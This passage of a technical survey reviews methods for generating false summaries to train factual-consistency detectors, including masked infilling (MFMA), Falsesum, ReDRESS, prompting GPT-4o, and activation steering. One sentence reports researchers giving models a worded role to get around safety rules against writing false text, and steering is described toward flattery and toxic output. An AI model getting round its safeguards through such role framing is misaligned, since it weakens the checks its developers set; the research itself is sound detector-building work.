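RegenEnt produced 732,986 negatives for XSum, about twice as many as MaskEnt, from the same references and the same number of attempts per entity. This is surprising because RegenEnt's summariser can read the article, so it might be expected to fail the novelty test more often than MaskEnt's BART, which works without the article. RegenEnt probably produced more because it writes the whole rest of the sentence, which gives it several chances to introduce a new name.

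### Hiding part of the source

In *Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2022) tried to balance two aims: making each negative certainly false and keeping it relevant to the article. They saw that these aims conflict, because the more a model can read, the more relevant its summary will be, but also the more likely the summary is to be correct.

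Their illustration is an article about the football coach Guus Hiddink, who was in charge of both Russia and Chelsea at the time. They masked parts of the reference and had BART fill them, once without the article and once with a partly masked version of it:

| Reference | Filled without the article | Filled with the masked article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one of the best managers | one of the most respected politicians | one of the most admired managers |
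| huge success at club and international level | success at the Olympics and World Cup | successful spells at Chelsea and Real Madrid |
| coach of Russia | President of Russia | manager of Russia |
| in charge of Chelsea | in charge of the country | in charge of the country |

Given only the word "Russia", BART turned a football coach into a head of state. A reader can reject that summary without reading the article closely. The other version has the right man in the right job, and its clearest mistake is that it has him coaching a national team until the end of the season, so a detector has to compare it with the article phrase by phrase.

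The method is called Mask-and-Fill with Masked Article, or MFMA. Lee and colleagues applied it to the 287,113 training examples of CNN/DailyMail:

1. Split the examples at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, find the noun phrases and entities in each article and each reference, and mask a fixed share of them in both.
3. Train BART to write the original reference from the masked reference and the masked article together.
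4. Mask the second half in the same way and have the trained model write a summary for each pair. These summaries are the negatives.

The references from the first half serve as the positives. The training loss in step 3 is

L = −Σₜ log P(*S*ₜ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁, *S̄*, *Ā*),

where *S*ₜ is word number *t* of the reference, *S̄* is the masked reference and *Ā* is the masked article. This is the ordinary loss for training a summariser, except that the inputs have holes in them. It does not reward mistakes at all. BART learns to restore the reference as well as it can, and it goes wrong where the masks have hidden too much. Splitting the data matters for this reason, because a model that had trained on the second half might remember the right answers.

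Suppose the model is given the tram source as "____ voted on Tuesday to spend £4.2m on ____. Bradford turned down ____ in 2019", and the reference as "____ approved £4.2m for ____". A natural completion of the reference would be "Bradford council approved £4.2m for a new bus station". The city is an intrinsic error and the bus station an extrinsic one, and both fit the masked source.

A detector trained on MFMA's negatives averaged 73.9% balanced accuracy on four sets of CNN/DailyMail summaries, against 62.8% for one trained on blind fills.

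Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reference altogether. In this variant, Masked Summarization (MSM), the model writes a complete summary from the masked article:

L = −Σₜ log P(*S*ₜ | *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁, *Ā*)

They used a small version of T5, which did better than BART here. Because the reference no longer fixes most of the wording, the summaries vary more, but they are also rougher. One summary of an article about a tropical storm put the storm about 270 miles from Fort Myers instead of Tampa, which is a good subtle error, but it also said the storm was "in effect" for the west coast of Florida. Lee and colleagues think that many of these negatives are too easy to spot, and the detector trained on them did less well.

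### Choosing which facts go wrong

MFMA controls how much the model can read, but not what kind of mistake it makes. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) gives the model material to make mistakes with. A program first breaks the source and the reference into predicates (what happened) and arguments (who, to whom, where or how). In the tram story, "vote", "spend" and "turn down" would be predicates, and "Leeds council", "Bradford" and "a similar plan" would be arguments. The program then shuffles the predicates and arguments into two lists, which don't show which argument belongs to which predicate.

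T5 receives the two lists, the reference with some predicates and arguments blanked out, and a code word that asks for an intrinsic or an extrinsic error. The contents of the lists change between training and use:

| Stage | Phrases in the lists | What T5 writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, intrinsic | From the source and the reference | The reference, with the right phrases taken from the lists |
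| Training, extrinsic | From the source only | The reference, with phrases that are not in the lists |
| Making negatives | From the source only | A new summary of the kind that the code asks for |

Under the intrinsic code, T5 learns to choose the phrases that fit best. When it generates negatives, the correct phrases have been removed, so it has to use wrong ones. Under the extrinsic code, it learns to write phrases that it can't copy. In one published example, "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges", an intrinsic error that combines two parts of the article. In another, an alliance that "is pressing for action at the climate change conference" became one that "is planning to impose limits on emissions".

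Because the lists contain verbs, Falsesum can turn the tram reference into "Bradford turned down £4.2m for a tram study", which changes both the actor and the action. Two further steps make the errors more natural. The program reduces the main word of each phrase to its dictionary form, so T5 has to learn which form fits the sentence. It also removes adjectives and adverbs from a tenth of the correct phrases during training, so "recently elected prime minister" might appear as "minister". T5 learns to put such details back, and later adds wrong ones.

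Utama and colleagues trained T5 on 394,774 single-sentence summaries from CNN/DailyMail and used it to corrupt another 262,692. They checked 200 of the results by hand and found the error in the intended place in about 95% of them. The code for an intrinsic error produced the right type 94% of the time, but the code for an extrinsic error did so only 65% of the time. Utama and colleagues suspect that copying a phrase from the input is easier for the model than inventing one.

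### Off topic or accidentally true

In the same hand check, only 86% of the intrinsic negatives and 81% of the extrinsic ones were unfaithful. In the rest, T5 had sometimes guessed the missing phrase and sometimes reworded it. For example, a reference about cocktail sales rising by more than 10% in two years became "Cocktails have soared in popularity over the past two years", which the article supports. Training a detector on this pair teaches it to treat a fair paraphrase as an error.

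Lee and colleagues' storm article shows MFMA moving from one failure to the other as the masks cover more of the article. The share of the reference under masks was 60% each time:

| Share of article phrases masked | What happened to the summary |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | It repeated the reference, except that it misspelled the storm's name, Andrea, as "Andea" |
| 60% | A storm warning for parts of the Florida coast became a tropical storm watch for the west coast of Florida |
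| 80% | "Little change in strength" became "a significant increase in strength" |
| 100% | A hurricane watch appeared for the East Coast |

At a masking rate of 40%, the supposed negative is a correct summary with a typing error. At 80%, it contradicts the article on a point the article covers, which is the kind of error a detector needs in its training data. MFMA has no rule like Cao and Wang's for discarding failures, so whether its negatives are actually false depends on the masking rate. No single rate can suit every article, because the main fact may appear once in a short report and five times in a long one.

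Drift is harder to count, but Utama and colleagues measured it indirectly. They trained a classifier to tell false summaries from true ones without reading the source, so it could rely only on how odd the text looked. It was right 69.4% of the time on Falsesum's data, where guessing would give 50%. On DocNLI, an earlier dataset in which a language model had replaced words and sentences in news summaries, it was right 78.5% of the time, and on FactCC's rule-based edits 82.2%. Falsesum's errors are less conspicuous, but they don't always make sense. One summary says the footballer Luis Suarez took three minutes "to ignite symbolism".

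An accidentally correct summary labelled "false" seems more damaging than an absurd one, because it trains the detector to reject correct summaries instead of just wasting a training example. Utama and colleagues still got a good detector from data with such labels, so some of this noise is tolerable.

Another option is to train the filling model on real falsehoods. *Improving Factual Error Correction by Learning to Inject Factual Errors* (2023) masks words in claims already known to be false and trains a model to restore them. When the mask covers the false part, the model can only restore the claim by writing an error. The model is then given masked true claims and, ideally, fills the masks with errors. But some masks in training miss the false part, and the paper acknowledges that the model will not always insert an error. The method also needs existing false claims, which most researchers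 in this field are short of. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) uses no masks and instead trains a model to read the whole source and write a plausible claim that conflicts with it.

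## Combining swaps and infilling with a distractor set

A corrupting model that reads the source stays on topic, but some sources are very long. In MIMIC-III, the notes on one hospital stay average 7,553 tokens, and BART can read only 1,024 at a time. Griffin Adams and a team from Columbia University and Amazon kept BART on topic without the notes by giving it a distractor set, a short list of medical terms taken from similar sentences elsewhere in the hospital's records. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes their method, ReDRESS ("reference distractor entity set swapping"). ReDRESS swaps some of a sentence's entities for terms in the set, deletes some of its words, and has BART write a complete sentence from what is left.

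### The errors it imitates

The team wanted to train a reviser to repair MIMIC-III's references, which doctors wrote, so they needed errors like those in the references rather than those that summarisers make. About 40% of the entities in these references do not occur in the patient's notes. Many are probably true, since a doctor knows things that the dataset leaves out. For example, it has no notes on the time a patient spent outside intensive care.

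Some of these sentences need only a small correction. In one reference, a chest tube "was removed without complications", but the matching note records only the removal, so deleting the last two words would fix it. Others need rewriting, such as one that mentions long-term antibiotics, a second heart problem and restarted medicines, when the closest notes mention only a catheter and some irregular heartbeats.

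From examples like these, the team drew four aims and gave each part of ReDRESS a job:

| Aim | Reason | Part of ReDRESS meant to achieve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural text | The real sentences read normally and are unfaithful only to the notes available | BART writes the final sentence |
| Many false entities | The real sentences contain many | Entity swaps |
| Varied severity | Some need two words deleted, others a complete rewrite | BART's rewriting, with a different number of swaps each time |
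| Same topic | Even the worst are about the right patient and illness | The distractor set |

ReDRESS corrupts only reference sentences that the notes seem to support. A sentence qualifies if all its entities occur in the notes and its wording is close to that of the best-matching passages, with a BERTScore precision of at least 0.75. These criteria left 417,318 sentences, 41% of the total.

### Building the set

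Each sentence gets its own distractor set, in three steps:

1. Turn every sentence in MIMIC-III's discharge summaries into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The team used BioSentVec, an embedding model for biomedical text.
2. Find the sentences whose embeddings are nearest to that of the sentence to be corrupted.
3. Collect the first 25 different medical concepts from those neighbours.

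The settings were different in an earlier draft of the paper, where the program searched the 250 nearest sentences and kept up to 25 concepts of each type, such as diagnoses.

According to the draft, the team searched for sentences, rather than taking related terms directly from a medical dictionary, because they wanted a variety of concepts on the same topic. A dictionary might list other lung infections next to pneumonia, but sentences about pneumonia also mention antibiotics, chest X-rays and oxygen. With those terms in the set, BART can get the treatment wrong as well as the diagnosis.

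For the tram reference, the nearest sentences in a news archive might be about a £6m bus station in Sheffield and a Network Rail project. A set of three entities from these sentences would be Sheffield, £6m and Network Rail.

### Training BART to undo the swaps

BART first learns to repair damaged sentences. It trains on ordinary sentences from discharge summaries, and nobody has to check whether the notes support them. The team left out test-set patients, sentences with no medical concepts, and sections such as billing codes and lab values.

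Here is one training example, made from "Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study":

1. Choose the number of entities to exchange, *k*. Here *k* = 1.
2. Exchange that many entities between the sentence and the set. Leeds and Sheffield change places, which gives "Sheffield council approved £4.2m for a tram study" and a set of Leeds, £6m and Network Rail.
3. Delete a span, here "approved", which leaves "Sheffield council ____ £4.2m for a tram study".
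4. Give BART the number 1, the altered set and the damaged sentence, and train it to write the original.

The loss has the same form as for a summariser:

L = −Σₜ log p(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, *k*, *E*′, *s*′),

where *s*ₜ is word number *t* of the original sentence, *E*′ is the set after the exchange and *s*′ is the damaged sentence. The number *k* enters as a special code at the start of the input.

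BART therefore learns that the code gives the number of misplaced entities and that the right ones are in the set. It has to identify which entity is wrong and which one should replace it. The tram example is hard because "Leeds council approved £4.2m" and "Sheffield council approved £6m" are equally believable without the article. Medical sentences offer more clues, since a drug usually has to suit the diagnosis.

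The program draws a new *k* for each sentence to vary the severity. According to the draft, any share of entities from none to all is equally likely to be swapped, so half of them change places on average. The program chooses the share of words to delete in the same way, so it deletes about half of them on average, compared with the 30% that BART's original training masked.

The draft also describes lightly shuffling the remaining words, a step the tram example leaves out. The program multiplies each word's position by 0.5, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and sorts the words by the result. Two neighbouring words switch order a little over a third of the time, while words ten places apart almost never do.

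### Making the original hard to recover

The team needed BART to make errors, but it had learned to undo swaps. If they had given it a sentence damaged in the same way, it would often have restored the original, so they made two changes to the input to prevent this.

- They hide the true entities. When "Leeds" leaves the sentence, it does not go into the set, so BART cannot copy it back.
- They overstate the number of swaps. After *k* exchanges, the code is *k* + 1, which leads BART to replace one entity too many.

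For the tram reference, again with one swap and "approved" deleted, BART receives "Sheffield council ____ £4.2m for a tram study" in every case. The sentences in the last column are invented, but they show how each change could affect the result:

| Changes made | Code | Set | Possible output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 | Leeds, £6m, Network Rail | Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
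| Hide the true entity | 1 | £6m, Network Rail | Network Rail approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
| Overstate the swaps | 2 | Leeds, £6m, Network Rail | Leeds council approved £6m for a tram study. |
| Both | 2 | £6m, Network Rail | Network Rail requested £6m for a tram study. |

Without either change, the output is the reference itself. Making both changes makes the actor, the sum and the action all wrong, though the sentence is still about money for a tram study.

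Falsesum also hides the true phrases, but Utama and colleagues drew the remaining ones from the source instead of from similar sentences.

Neither change guarantees an error, since BART can still guess the missing entity. The team generates five versions of each sentence, randomly corrupting it anew each time, and uses the least supported one as a faulty input when training the reviser.

### How ReDRESS compares with swapping or infilling alone

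The team compared ReDRESS with simpler methods on sentences that the notes supported. One baseline swaps entities for random ones of the same type, drawn in proportion to how often each occurs in the records. Another draws the replacements from the distractor set. A third uses BART with only deletion and shuffling, without entity swaps or the distractor set. The last two methods are versions of ReDRESS that each lack one of the changes just described.

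| Method | Hallucination rate | BERTScore | Coherence | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random swaps | 45 | 91.5 | 70.0 | 16 |
| Swaps from the set | 32 | 93.2 | 73.9 | 14 |
| Infilling without swaps or set | 21 | 90.1 | 67.7 | 21 |
| ReDRESS | 38 | 87.0 | 72.6 | 23 |
| ReDRESS without the overstated number | 28 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 22 |
| ReDRESS without hiding | 27 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 19 |

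All figures are out of 100. BERTScore measures similarity to the original sentence, so a lower score means the sentence was altered more. Diversity is the share of words in one corrupted version of a sentence that don't appear in another corrupted version of it.

Coherence needs more explanation because the team's main conclusion depends on it. The score comes from ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes. It estimates the probability that one sentence follows another, and the coherence of a text is the average over its neighbouring pairs:

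coherence = mean of P(sentence *i* + 1 follows sentence *i*)

*FFCI* (2020), a framework for evaluating summaries, introduced this form of the measure to judge a text's flow without being limited by its factual content. The team presumably applied it to a single corrupted sentence by putting the sentence back between its original neighbours. The untouched sentences scored 75.8.

ReDRESS altered the sentences most and produced the most varied errors. Its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of infilling alone. Random swapping had an even higher rate, but it replaced entities without regard to topic. No method was best on every measure. The table gives no margins of error, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

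### Are swaps incoherent?

The coherence scores do not support the team's conclusion that entity swaps alone produce incoherent sentences. Swaps from the distractor set scored 73.9, the highest of any method and 1.3 points above ReDRESS. Even random swaps scored higher than infilling alone.

The problem may have been that swaps alone produce "incorrect" sentences, as the earlier draft's conclusion says. That draft's table also has a column for correctness, which the published version dropped. Correctness is the share of words in a sentence that BioELECTRA classifies as original. BioELECTRA is a biomedical language model trained to detect words that another model has substituted for the originals.

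With both scores, the four main methods form a two-by-two comparison:

| Method | Uses the set | BART rewrites the sentence | Coherence | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random swaps | No | No | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| Swaps from the set | Yes | No | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| Infilling without swaps or set | No | Yes | 67.7 | 86.3 |
| ReDRESS | Yes | Yes | 72.6 | 85.1 |
| Original sentences | – | – | 75.8 | 87.2 |

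Coherence depends mainly on the distractor set. Using the set raised the coherence score by 3.9 points for swaps and 4.9 for infilling, while having BART rewrite the sentence lowered it slightly in both cases. This makes sense because coherence measures how well neighbouring sentences fit together. A sentence about a lung infection still fits its neighbours if one antibiotic replaces another, but is less likely to fit if the replacement is a random drug, such as one for epilepsy.

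Correctness depends mainly on rewriting with BART. The two methods that only swap have the lowest scores, and rewriting added 7.1 points without the distractor set and 2.6 with it. BART can adjust the words around a new entity, while a swap leaves them unchanged. If "antibiotics" replaces "a chest tube" in "a chest tube was removed", a swap gives "antibiotics was removed", but BART could write "antibiotics were stopped".

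So the team's original point about correctness holds up, but swaps are not incoherent by the paper's measure. Both scores are only estimates by other models. Training a classifier without the source, as Utama and colleagues did, would test more directly whether a detector could learn to recognise ReDRESS's sentences from their style.

### What the set contributes

The distractor set's clearest benefit is keeping the errors on topic. The four versions that use it score between 72.4 and 73.9 for coherence, while the two without it score 70.0 and 67.7. Given a list of clubs and managers, BART would probably not have made the football coach Guus Hiddink the President of Russia, even without the article as input.

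Drawing replacements from the distractor set makes fewer sentences false. With plain swaps, using the set instead of the whole collection cut the hallucination rate from 45% to 32%, probably because related terms are often already in the patient's notes. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, counted an average of 1,181 mentions of medical entities in the notes for one stay. In the draft's examples of ReDRESS output, all the new entities except terminal ileitis, an inflammation of the small intestine, occur somewhere in that patient's notes.

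In this report's terms, most of those examples are therefore intrinsic errors, even though BART never saw the notes. They may be good training material, because a detector cannot catch them just by checking whether a term occurs in the notes. But some may not be errors. If BART adds "cough" to a sentence about a patient with pneumonia and the notes mention a cough, the new sentence could be faithful.

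Most of ReDRESS's advantage over plain infilling in hallucination rate seems to come from the two changes to BART's input. Plain infilling reached 21% and ReDRESS reached 38%. Removing the overstated number alone lowered ReDRESS's rate to 28%, and removing hiding alone lowered it to 27%. If the two effects add up, ReDRESS with neither change would reach about 17%, below plain infilling. The effects may overlap, so confirming this would require a run without both changes.

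The draft also reports that adding foreign entities to a sentence had little effect on its hallucination rate, because BART was good at spotting the ones that didn't belong. Removing true entities had the strongest effect of all the kinds of damage, which the draft attributes to their absence from the set. Swapping therefore causes errors mostly by removing the right entity, which leaves BART to fill the gap without it.

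A side experiment suggests that learning to undo swaps has some value of its own. The team trained a summariser starting from ReDRESS, with neither change made to the input. Its hallucination rate was 22.3%, compared with 25.6% when training started from ordinary BART and 26.9% when it started from a version trained without swaps. Summarising is a different task from making errors, though, and the version without swaps also had no distractor set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

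### How close to real unsupported sentences?

The team aimed for a hallucination rate of 40%, the rate across MIMIC-III's references, and noted that ReDRESS came close with 38%. This target is too low because the 40% covers all reference sentences, including the 41% that count as supported and so have no unsupported entities. ReDRESS is meant to imitate the remaining sentences, where the rate must be higher. If entities were spread evenly over the sentences, it would be about 68% (40 divided by 0.59).

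The two rates may also not count the same thing. The 40% refers to entities missing from the notes, but in the draft's examples, an entity counts as hallucinated if it is new to the sentence, even when it occurs elsewhere in the notes. If the 38% includes such entities, ReDRESS is further from the target than it looks.

The table has no measure of the third aim, varied severity. An average BERTScore of 87.0 shows that ReDRESS changes sentences more than the other methods do, but not whether it produces a good mix of slight and severe errors. However, the draft reports that more damage to the input leads to more false entities and a larger change in meaning, without making the text less coherent or plausible, so the amount of damage can be used to control severity.

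None of these scores measures how many of the sentences are unfaithful. Falsesum also hides the true phrases, yet when Utama and colleagues checked its negatives by hand, they found that some were faithful. Checking ReDRESS the same way would require a reader with medical training.

Anyone can download the trained model, *redress-clinical-hallucination-generator*, from Hugging Face, but it is built for hospital records. Another field would need its own tagger, a collection of sentences to search and a newly trained BART. This may be why Adams and colleagues went back to separate masking and swapping programs in 2023, when they worked on chemistry and biomedical papers as well as hospital records. The separate programs also let them set the share of noun phrases masked and the share of entities swapped independently.

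## Instructing a language model to write the errors

ReDRESS is hard to move to a new field, but a large language model that follows instructions, such as GPT-4o, needs only a new prompt. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of novels, lists prompting as the recent successor to FactCC's entity swaps. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Describe one kind of error in a prompt, often with a few examples.
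2. Give the model a correct text and ask it to introduce that error.
3. Check the result, usually with a second prompt, and discard it if it fails.

A model prompted to change a number might rewrite the tram reference as "Leeds council approved £3.8m for a tram study". If prompted to add a fact, it might write "Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study after a public consultation".

### Replacing a fact or adding one

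Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, used prompts for these two operations. They worked at the travel company Expedia and wanted to test how well automatic judges score the faithfulness of texts such as summaries of customer-service chats. They had too few real errors for the test, so they had GPT-4o rewrite 1,393 correct sentences in two ways. One prompt asked for a similar sentence with a contradictory fact. In one example, GPT-4o changed a booking charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50. The other prompt asked it to add a new fact, and in another example it added that the charge was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14.

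Jing and colleagues call these errors intrinsic and extrinsic. But their prompts contain only the sentence, not the source, so GPT-4o had to make up the replacement. Unless 899.50 appears in the chat, the wrong material in both cases comes from outside the source. To get intrinsic errors reliably, one would have to include the source in the prompt and ask for a wrong name or number from it.

The prompts are adapted to each dataset because a general one might produce errors that are too obvious. The prompt for property descriptions suggests changing a number, a location or an amenity, to imitate errors such as a model confusing "3-bedroom" with "2-bathroom". Most of the prompts also ask for a subtle change. In one result, a pool in a soundproof room became a pool in a "mostly" soundproof room.

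To control the share of false sentences, they took 51 summaries of exactly five sentences and replaced one, two, three, four or all five sentences, chosen at random, with their false versions. Each replacement adds 20 percentage points. (*TrueBrief* (2026) also varies the share of altered sentences.) This controls the number of false sentences exactly, but not the number of false facts, since a sentence with one wrong fact out of four counts as entirely false. GPT-4 then scored the summaries from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful):

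| False sentences | Fact replaced | Fact added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| 20% | 3.23 | 4.13 |
| 40% | 2.26 | 3.15 |
| 100% | 1.06 | 1.29 |

Adding two facts lowered the score about as much as replacing one, partly because the scoring instructions were lenient towards additions that would not harm the reader.

Jing and colleagues also tuned a small detector from Vectara on GPT-4o's additions to property descriptions. Its average error on the five-point scale fell from 1.22 to 0.56, slightly below GPT-4's 0.66. However, its error on correct single sentences rose from 0.57 to 0.90. GPT-4o also wrote the false sentences in the test, so the detector may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's additions as well as to check the source.

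### HaluEval and FAVA

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false versions of 10,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries, along with 20,000 false answers and dialogue replies. ChatGPT produced two candidates for each text, one from instructions given all at once and one from instructions given in stages over a conversation. The researchers then showed ChatGPT examples in which one candidate was correct and asked it to choose the correct one from each new pair. Both candidates in the new pairs were meant to be false, so this was a way to select the more convincing one.

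When Li and colleagues later asked ChatGPT whether summaries contained hallucinations, it was right only 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest this was because the false summaries were very similar to the correct ones. Some of the summaries meant to be false may also have been faithful. If one of the two candidates was faithful by accident, the filter would probably have chosen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data still needs quality control.

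Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, used prompts to make training data for FAVA, a model that marks and corrects errors in answers to factual questions. They started from Wikipedia passages, which ChatGPT paraphrased as blog posts, speeches and other genres, and from a smaller set of questions and answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then inserted six kinds of error, shown here with invented tram examples:

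| Kind of error | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong entity | Bradford council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
| Wrong relation | Leeds council rejected £4.2m for a tram study. |
| Contradictory sentence | Leeds council has never voted on trams. |
| Invented thing | The study will use the council's TramSight system. |
| Opinion | It is the best decision the council has ever made. |
| Unverifiable claim | Councillors celebrated with a private dinner. |

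The models added one kind of error at a time and left the earlier errors in place. They tagged every deletion and insertion with its type of error, so a program could recover both the false passage and its correction. Mishra and colleagues discarded passages that broke the tagging rules.

Annotators scored 50 of the passages from 0 to 2, where 1 meant that at least half the errors met a criterion and 2 meant that all did. The passages averaged 1.66 for following the definitions and 1.36 for realism. When a model had to insert all the errors at once, the averages were 1.1 and 0.9.

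Later work follows the same pattern with newer models:

- *HAD* (2025) describes 90,088 examples that GPT-4o wrote from definitions and three examples of each kind of error. GPT-4o also checked the results and passed 82.3% of them, though it may have missed the same problems as a checker that it caused as a writer.
- *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) gives GPT-4.1 mini an article, its summary and one summary sentence to replace with a sentence containing a made-up detail.
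- *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes about 48,000 question-answering examples in four languages, with errors written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.
- *FaithLens* (2025) uses a language model to add explanations to a detector's training examples.
- *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) includes prompts for errors by AI agents, such as false tool calls.

### How prompting compares with swapping

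With a prompt, researchers can request any error they can describe, but the model sometimes makes a different kind of edit from the one requested, which a swap program never does. The model may also refuse. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, had to give their models a carefully worded role to get around safety rules against writing false text.

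Researchers still have to think of the right errors to ask for. Xie and colleagues prompted six models to write bad dialogue replies containing nonsense, irrelevant content or wrong entities. They then trained detectors without the wrong-entity examples and tested them on wrong entities. On one dataset, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On the other two it fell by 0.13 and 0.18.

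Swaps give exact labels for the false words, but a prompted model can make changes without marking them. *HAD* lists wrongly identified spans among the problems its filter must catch. Comparing the original and edited summaries afterwards would mislabel harmless rewording as error, as Zhou and colleagues' edit distances did. It is safer to have a program make the change, as in *Beyond Document Grounding*. None of this work measures how much less accurate labels from prompting are than labels from swaps.

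Swapping entities is also cheaper than prompting a language model. Mishra and colleagues spent about $3,000 on 35,074 examples, or roughly 9 cents each, and stopped because they had reached their budget. At that rate, a dataset the size of FactCC's would cost about $86,000, while swapping needs only a tagger and some computing time. Prompting was still far cheaper than labelling by hand, for which they paid $3.50 per answer. Prices have since fallen. When Jing and colleagues had models score a text and explain the score, GPT-4 cost 4.5 cents per text and GPT-4o mini cost 0.03 cents.

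Errors written by a prompted language model are probably more fluent than same-type entity swaps, but no study seems to have compared the two directly on summaries. The nearest measurements are of how hard such errors are to detect in other tasks. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, GPT-5.1 detected 66% of the false citations written by a language model and 85% of those made by altering citations.

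*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports a larger gap for detectors that use embeddings to compare the meanings of texts. These detectors raised no false alarms when the false answers came from other questions, but flagged every correct answer in HaluEval. The paper calls HaluEval's errors "real", although ChatGPT wrote them on request. An answer to a different question is also much easier to spot than Bradford in place of Leeds.

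### Traces of the model that wrote the error

A fluent error can still have a recognisable style. Several of GPT-4o's additions in Jing and colleagues' data are odd comparisons that begin with "much like". One compares a satisfied customer to Jane Goodall after her research on chimpanzees, and another compares a booking problem to the Apollo 13 mission. A detector trained on enough of these could learn to flag "much like" without using the source. It could also use sentence length as a clue, because added facts make sentences longer.

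Xie and colleagues tried to remove such clues. They had a language model describe the style of the correct replies, including their length and tone, and added this description to the prompt for the false ones. This reduced the average of three measures of distance between the false and correct replies by 7–12%. The benefit to detectors was small. On false replies written with the style description, detectors trained on replies of the same kind had an average F1 of 0.938, compared with 0.930 for detectors trained on replies written without it.

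The choice of model mattered more. The same detectors scored 0.938 on errors written by the model that had produced their training data, but 0.846 on errors written by other models. This drop suggests that detectors learn some of a particular model's habits along with the errors. Mixing training data from several models raised the score on other models' errors to 0.878.

*HalluPeer* (2026) found much less of this in scientific peer reviews. Detectors trained on errors written by Qwen3-32B did almost as well on errors written by Mistral and Llama models, with F1 usually changing by no more than 0.05. But all three models followed the same error definitions and procedure, so the test would not reveal a pattern that they shared.

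A classifier that never sees the source, like the one Utama and colleagues used on Falsesum, could reveal patterns that prompted errors share. *HALLMARK* includes a simple version of this test for citations. A classifier given only the title length, number of authors and year was 4.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label. There seems to be no comparable figure for summaries with prompted errors.

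### Making the model err by itself

Two newer methods try to make a model produce errors without asking for them. In one, from *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a language model writes a source that is easy to misread. For example, a financial report might mix the figures of two companies so closely that a summariser is likely to confuse them. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call such errors semi-natural because the model really makes them, but under conditions that researchers arranged to cause them. The summariser may still summarise the source correctly, so someone has to check each summary.

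The other method, activation steering, changes a model's internal state while it writes. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tested whether this gives better training data than prompting. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which it updates layer by layer. For unfaithfulness, the method works like this:

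1. Take 128 pairs of answers, one unfaithful and one faithful. Run them through the model and record the hidden state *h* at the last token.
2. Find the direction that separates the two groups. The simplest way is to average the differences: *v* = (1/N) Σᵢ (*h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)), where *x*ᵢ⁺ is the unfaithful answer in pair *i* and *x*ᵢ⁻ the faithful one.
3. Ask the model for a faithful answer to a new question, but add the direction to its hidden state as it writes: *h* ← *h* + λ*v*. A larger λ pushes harder towards unfaithfulness.

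They tried four ways of finding *v*, ten values of λ and two sizes of the open model OLMo-2. Besides unfaithfulness, they steered towards hallucination (false statements with no source to check them against), flattery and toxic language.

Stronger steering generally produced more of the unwanted behaviour but made the text less coherent and less varied. Variety across answers fell as the steering strength λ rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. It was measured by how much a set of answers could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. For unfaithfulness, the variety of words within each answer hardly changed, so the main problem was that the answers became more alike.

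Next, they replaced the bad examples in existing training sets with steered or prompted ones from the smaller OLMo-2 and trained a detector on each version. The results are AUROC scores, the probability that the detector rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one (0.5 is chance):

| Source of the bad examples | Unfaithfulness | Hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 0.768 | 0.998 |
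| Prompting | 0.620 | 0.989 |
| Steering, best setting | 0.697 | 0.991 |

The hallucination test was too easy to show much difference between the methods. On unfaithfulness, the detector did worse when prompted examples replaced the original ones, and steering recovered about half of that loss. The table shows the setting that scored best on the test data, but choosing the setting on the separate validation data still gives about 0.69. Of the 28 settings, 19 beat prompting on unfaithfulness, but only two did on hallucination and none on toxic language.

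The prompting baseline was weaker than the methods described above. It had OLMo-2 write a new unfaithful answer of about three sentences, rather than insert a specified error into a correct answer. The experiment therefore does not show whether steering beats FAVA-style editing or entity swaps.

Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by a combined score for unwanted behaviour, coherence and diversity. For unfaithfulness, that score correlated only weakly with how good the detector was (0.10 to 0.27, depending on the measure of diversity). Coherence alone had a stronger correlation, at 0.60. In 24 further runs that steered only one layer, the combined score's correlation rose to between 0.62 and 0.65.

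## Training detectors

Researchers made most of the false summaries described so far to train detectors, which usually output the probability that the source supports the summary.

### From two texts to one probability

The usual starting point is BERT or a similar language model, which represents each token in context as a list of numbers. A program joins the source and the summary into one input and puts a special marker in front. The marker has no meaning of its own, so its numbers can come to reflect how well the two texts fit together. A small extra layer turns those numbers into a probability *p* that the summary is faithful. Training adjusts the layer and the language model together to reduce the loss

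L = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

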